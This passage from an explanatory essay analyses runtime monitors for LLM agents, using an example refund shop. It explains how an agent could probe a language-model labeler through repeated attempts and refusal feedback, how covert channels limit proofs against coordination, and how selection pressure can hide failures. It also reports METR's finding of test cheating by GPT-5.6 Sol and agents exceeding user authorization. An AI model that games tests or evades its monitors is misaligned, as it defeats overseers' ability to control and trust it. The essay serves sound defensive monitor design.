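A shop would struggle to copy this approach because it requires a simulator that shows the real consequences of each action. ReGuard is also trained for one fixed specification, so a new rule requires new training, whereas an ordinary monitor can load another formula.

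### When the numbers expire

Layer one still holds when the shop replaces its model, but the probabilities may no longer be accurate. The shop estimated them from earlier runs, and a change to the system can make new runs different. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists changes in tool interfaces as one cause and notes that agents can also alter their own environment. An agent that adapts to its monitor can also invalidate the estimates.

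Each change affects different terms of the shop's sum:

| Change | Terms that need new evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new model runs the agent | labeler, specification | It words its requests differently, so supervisors reply differently, and it may take courses of action that the old model never tried |
| A tool gains an option to pay in store credit | abstraction, specification | Events may not show the credit, and no rule limits it |
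| The shop adds a second payment service | mediation, abstraction | Payments may have a new route around the monitor |
| Customers arrive from a new market | labeler, specification | The shop receives unfamiliar requests and replies |

A learned chain needs new traces after any of these changes, and monitors with a statistical limit on false alarms have a similar restriction. *Learn then Bet* (2026) builds such monitors with *testing by betting*, in which the monitor places imaginary bets against the assumption that a run is harmless. If the bets are fair for harmless runs, the probability that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so an alarm set at 20 goes off in at most 5% of harmless runs. This does not limit missed violations, and if harmful runs are rare, most alarms may still be false. The paper's argument also relies on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs carries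 no information. A change of model breaks this assumption, because the later runs come from a different agent.

The shop will not always know when a provider has updated a model or a supervisor has started using a new phrase. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing continuously for such shifts, and suggests that developers may have to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them when a test detects one. But detection takes time. Suppose the labeler's false-approval rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and staff check 100 unapproved replies a week. They have a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first week, and need about three weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, a single error is weak evidence of a change, because at the old rate they would still have a 26% chance of finding at least one in three weeks.

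Language models can speed this up by labeling more cases than staff can. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model, which shortened the average time to an alarm in question-answering tests. More accurate labeling models gave tighter bounds. The shop still needs the human labels, because without them it would be using one labeler with an unknown error rate to check another.

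## Ask what still holds when a capable agent understands the monitor

The limits in the shop's sum come from runs in which nobody was trying to make a condition fail. A capable agent might try, even without malice, if it can predict how the labeler will read a reply and treats a refusal as an obstacle to its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to help, it makes a mistake, it follows instructions planted by an outsider, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last, but its internal incident log includes agents that went beyond what users had authorized while trying to help them.

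Layer one holds for all of these agents, since it covers every sequence of calls, including the one the most capable agent would choose. The shop could publish rule 1 and the monitor's source code without weakening the theorem, as long as the agent cannot change either. Outcome safety, however, depends on conditions that the agent's choices can affect.

### Conditions that the agent can affect

A condition is *agent-independent* if it holds whatever calls the agent makes, and *agent-dependent* if the agent's choices can make it fail. The same condition can be either, depending on how the shop secures it.

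| Condition | Secured for any agent | Supported only by past runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The network lets only the monitor reach the payment service | Last month's payments all match a trace |
| Action abstraction | Scripts run under an account that cannot pay | No script has made a payment so far |
| Labeler | Fixed code checks a signature that the agent cannot produce | A language model made no false approval in 2,995 tests |
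| Specification | The specification rules out every harmful run | No compliant run has caused harm so far |
| The monitor itself | A proof covers every possible call | The monitor has passed its tests |

The entries in the middle column don't depend on what the agent knows. If the shop removes `run_script`, an agent that understands the reason still has no script tool. The entries in the right column describe what earlier agents did, and a new agent may do something else.

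A guarantee that relies on isolation should list it as an assumption, because isolation depends on software working correctly. An agent that can run code might find a flaw in the sandbox that the shop's tests missed. People can also undo the isolation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that many of these rules in effect allowed any command. Auto Mode, the language-model monitor for Claude Code, ignores the broadest of these rules while it is active, because commands that matched them would otherwise never reach its classifier.

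For the specification, the middle column is an ideal that nobody can prove. The agent doesn't affect whether the specification has a gap, but it does affect how often runs go through that gap. One model might use a single approval for two refunds in 1% of runs, while another might do it whenever a customer asks.

### Models that exploit a stated criterion

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found a large difference between meeting a criterion and doing the intended task when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before the model's success rate falls to 50%. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored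 these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, but the effect of cheating on the estimate is relevant to a monitor. A scorer that accepted the cheating runs would have produced an estimate more than 20 times as high. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

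These results do not give the shop a value for P(S), because the tasks were software problems, no monitor was blocking calls, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But they are a good reason not to assume that an agent will overlook a gap in the rules just because earlier agents did.

### What an error rate means after many attempts

Suppose the labeler wrongly reports approval for 0.1% of replies in which the supervisor did not approve. If the agent keeps asking and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false approval after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

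| Attempts | Chance of at least one false approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The last row comes from the same equation as the 2,995 tests the shop needed to support a rate of 0.1%. A labeler that only just meets that standard will probably give at least one false approval to an agent that makes as many attempts as the testers did.

The risk can be higher than it would be with independent attempts. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the labeler reads reply *x* as an approval although the supervisor gave none. A test on ordinary replies estimates the average of *q* over those replies. That average can be 0.1% even if the labeler is wrong every time on one reply in a thousand and never on the others. If an agent can choose a request that produces that one reply, it needs only one attempt. The union bound limits the risk from 200 attempts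 to 20% only if each attempt has an error rate of at most 0.1%, and the test showed that only for replies that nobody had chosen to cause errors.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* altered the account data behind the original rule about known payees, which had looked sound on ordinary runs. The rule then reversed its verdict on 94% of the payments it had flagged. A similar rule for email recipients did so in 99% of cases. The repaired rules did so in 0%, though the paper claims this only for the kind of interference it tested.

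Anthropic's published figures for Auto Mode also vary with the inputs:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share that Auto Mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorized | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands planted in a study of human reviewers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, before and after Anthropic improved the classifier | 12%, then 7% |

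The first two rows describe an earlier version of the classifier, so differences in the inputs do not explain all of the variation. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were deliberately difficult. It isn't an upper limit either, since a different attacker might find more weaknesses. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those missed before the improvement, but missed about 2% of those caught before it.

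In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the earlier version, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This is the false approval that breaks rule 1. To make such errors harder for an agent to cause, Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. The agent then can't argue for its action, but the classifier's verdict is still agent-dependent because the agent chooses the calls.

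A test in which every attack fails also needs a comparison without the monitor. The company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with Auto Mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without Auto Mode, so the test provides little evidence about the monitor's contribution. The attackers had also optimized their attacks against an older model.

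### What refusals reveal

Each refusal gives the agent information about the monitor. A plain yes or no carries at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. An explanation carries more. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a refused call returns the condition that failed, advice specific to that policy, and the data the agent should have used to derive its arguments. In work by He and colleagues, the model also receives the reason for a refusal and can try again.

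These explanations help a cooperative agent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested five models with bare refusals and with refusals that included feedback. Feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, agents later completed 9.1% of refused actions correctly, for example after obtaining a missing confirmation, compared with 5.5% without it. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

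The same information can make a monitor less safe, depending on what it reveals. Telling the agent that order 17 needs an approval does no harm, because layer one holds even if the agent has the full text of rule 1. Telling it the outcome of a signature check is also harmless if it can't produce a signature. But if the labeler is a language model, the agent can learn where the labeler makes mistakes from its verdicts on different replies, and it learns faster if each verdict comes with a detailed reason. The monitor can name the rule and the missing approval, which are all an honest agent needs to continue, without explaining how the labeler interpreted the supervisor's words.

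Withholding the rules would be a poor alternative because agents would waste more calls, and a capable agent could still infer much of the specification from the monitor's refusals. A guarantee that depends on secrecy holds only while the agent has not worked out the rules, and the shop cannot easily tell whether it has.

### Limits on attempts

A limit on refusals bounds the number of attempts in the calculation. Auto Mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session and hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if no one is available. Only the limit of 20 bounds the whole session, because the other applies to consecutive refusals. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1%, 20 attempts give a 2.0% chance of at least one false approval. At an error rate of 17%, 20 attempts give a 98% chance, and even three give 43%. A limit on attempts therefore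 works only if the error rate is also low, and it doesn't protect against an input that causes an error on the first try.

A stricter rule requires a new human decision for each attempt. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, does this for confirmations. In one of its airline cases, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the monitor blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a staff member. This inconvenienced the customer, but the retried booking could have differed from the one they had confirmed.

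The refund shop could similarly allow three approval requests per order before the agent has to stop. At the 0.1% rate, this limits the chance of a false approval to about 0.3% per order. The shop has to count requests per order, because otherwise an agent could get three more by starting a new session.

### When a person decides

Escalation replaces the labeler's decision with a person's, and people also make mistakes. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

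This comparison supports Anthropic's decision to make its own product the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects than in a test environment. But the decline within a session is plausible, and Anthropic's usage data suggest a similar habit. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

Careless escalation can cancel the benefit of a limit. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts against a labeler with a 0.1% error rate, and a person then decides whether to allow the action. If that person is as inattentive as the testers and approves 86.4% of dangerous requests, the total probability of a wrong approval is

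> 2.0% + 98.0% × 86.4% ≈ 87%

If the session ended after 20 refusals, the probability would be 2.0%. A reviewer who receives a rare alert about 20 refusals would probably look more closely than a tester who has clicked through dozens of routine prompts, but the shop should test this before relying on it. It can show the refused calls with each escalation and send each reviewer only a few cases. For actions where a mistake would be serious, it can end the session and require staff to handle the order outside the agent's system.

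### Totals across sessions and agents

A per-session limit doesn't limit the total across sessions. If a rule allows at most $500 in refunds per session, an agent can refund $20,000 over 40 sessions without violating it. Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C starts every run with an empty trace, so its guarantees apply to one run at a time.

To limit a total, the monitor has to keep the count outside the session, as it does with the state of each order. The shop could allow at most 20 refunds in any 24 hours, counted across all agents. A monitor can enforce this rule even though it involves time, because only another refund call can break it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* includes a similar rule that allows at most two changes to a device within six hours. On logs the researchers wrote themselves, the engine flagged the third change in a burst and allowed changes that were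 further apart.

A refund limit per customer account doesn't bound the shop's total refunds if someone can keep opening accounts. Limiting the payment service's own daily total is safer, since every refund adds to it regardless of the name on the refund. The service must check and update the total in a single transaction.

Delegation creates a similar problem for approvals. When one agent assigns work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. As Anthropic points out, the task then looks fully authorized to a classifier that monitors only the second agent. Auto Mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it is still recognizable as the first agent's own choice, and can refuse it. It checks again when the results come back, but then only adds a warning. For the refund agents, approved(o) should come from the approval service in every session,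 never from another agent's message.

### The limit on proving that agents do not communicate

A rule about totals holds whether or not the agents coordinate, which is useful because it is very hard to guarantee that agents can't communicate. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers can show them as evidence.

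Lampson described three kinds of channel:

- *Storage*, which the program can write and another program can read.
- *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill that the owner receives for the program's work.
- *Covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

Under his rule, which is sufficient to prevent leaks, the program must keep no memory between uses and call no other program. He considered this total isolation impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information. The alternative is to find and block every channel, but he thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. As long as the program has any effect, however weak, on something another program can observe, it can use a suitable code to send a message reliably, though perhaps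 very slowly.

A tool-call monitor has the same limit. Its trace contains the events its designers chose to record, and two agents on shared computers affect each other in ways that produce no event. Isolation can remove many of these channels, and they stay removed whatever the agents know. But the shop can't prove that it has listed every remaining channel, so it shouldn't base a guarantee on the claim that its agents cannot coordinate.

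Lampson's less demanding suggestion was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. For a legitimate channel, this limit is easy to calculate. If the receipt is always one of four fixed texts, the choice of text carries at most two bits, and 1,000 receipts carry at most 2,000 bits. This calculation leaves out other signals, such as when the agent sends the receipt. Even two bits can reveal whether a customer owes money, so a low rate protects a large database better than it protects a single fact.

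### Independence from the model and selection pressure

Supporters of formal monitors argue that a monitor separate from the model is valuable because it doesn't require trusting the model. It can refuse an unapproved refund whatever the agent's reason for proposing it. Anthropic makes this argument for its own monitor, which can block an action even if the model conceals its reasons, provided the action breaks a rule.

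The argument is sound for layer one and for every agent-independent condition. If the payment service requires a signed, single-use approval for the exact order and amount, an agent can't pay without one, however capable it is. But the argument doesn't extend to a language-model labeler, because the shop then trusts the agent not to produce replies that the labeler misreads. The argument also can't rule out harm that the specification permits.

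Critics can reply that monitoring changes which failures remain. Training a model on runs that finish without refusals rewards anything that avoids a refusal, including both proper compliance and harmful actions that the monitor doesn't represent. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. Trying several models and keeping the one with the fewest refusals favors the same behaviors.

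Suppose that in 10,000 runs the monitor refuses 100 unapproved refunds, and the agent also makes five approved refunds for items that never came back. The rules permit those five because no tool reads the warehouse records. With a new model, refusals fall to ten. The shop is better off if permitted but undeserved refunds stay at five, and loses more money than before if they rise to 60, but the monitor's log looks the same in both cases.

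METR raises a related concern in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary tests before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also supports OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

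Selection pressure can't invalidate layer one or give an agent a credential that the shop has withheld. It acts on the conditions that depend on the agent, so it matters more for some harms than for others. For unapproved refunds, the shop can secure nearly every condition in the payment service, which leaves few conditions where selection pressure could cause failures. For misleading replies to customers, almost everything depends on a labeler that reads free text. There is still little evidence on how agents adapt to a temporal-logic monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* leaves the question to future work, since no agent ran during the study.

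A shop can look for failures that have moved outside what the monitor checks by comparing a random sample of completed refunds with records the agent can't write to, such as the warehouse's list of returned items. It should not use the results to train the agent or choose between models, because that would favor agents whose failures the audit misses, as can already happen with the monitor.
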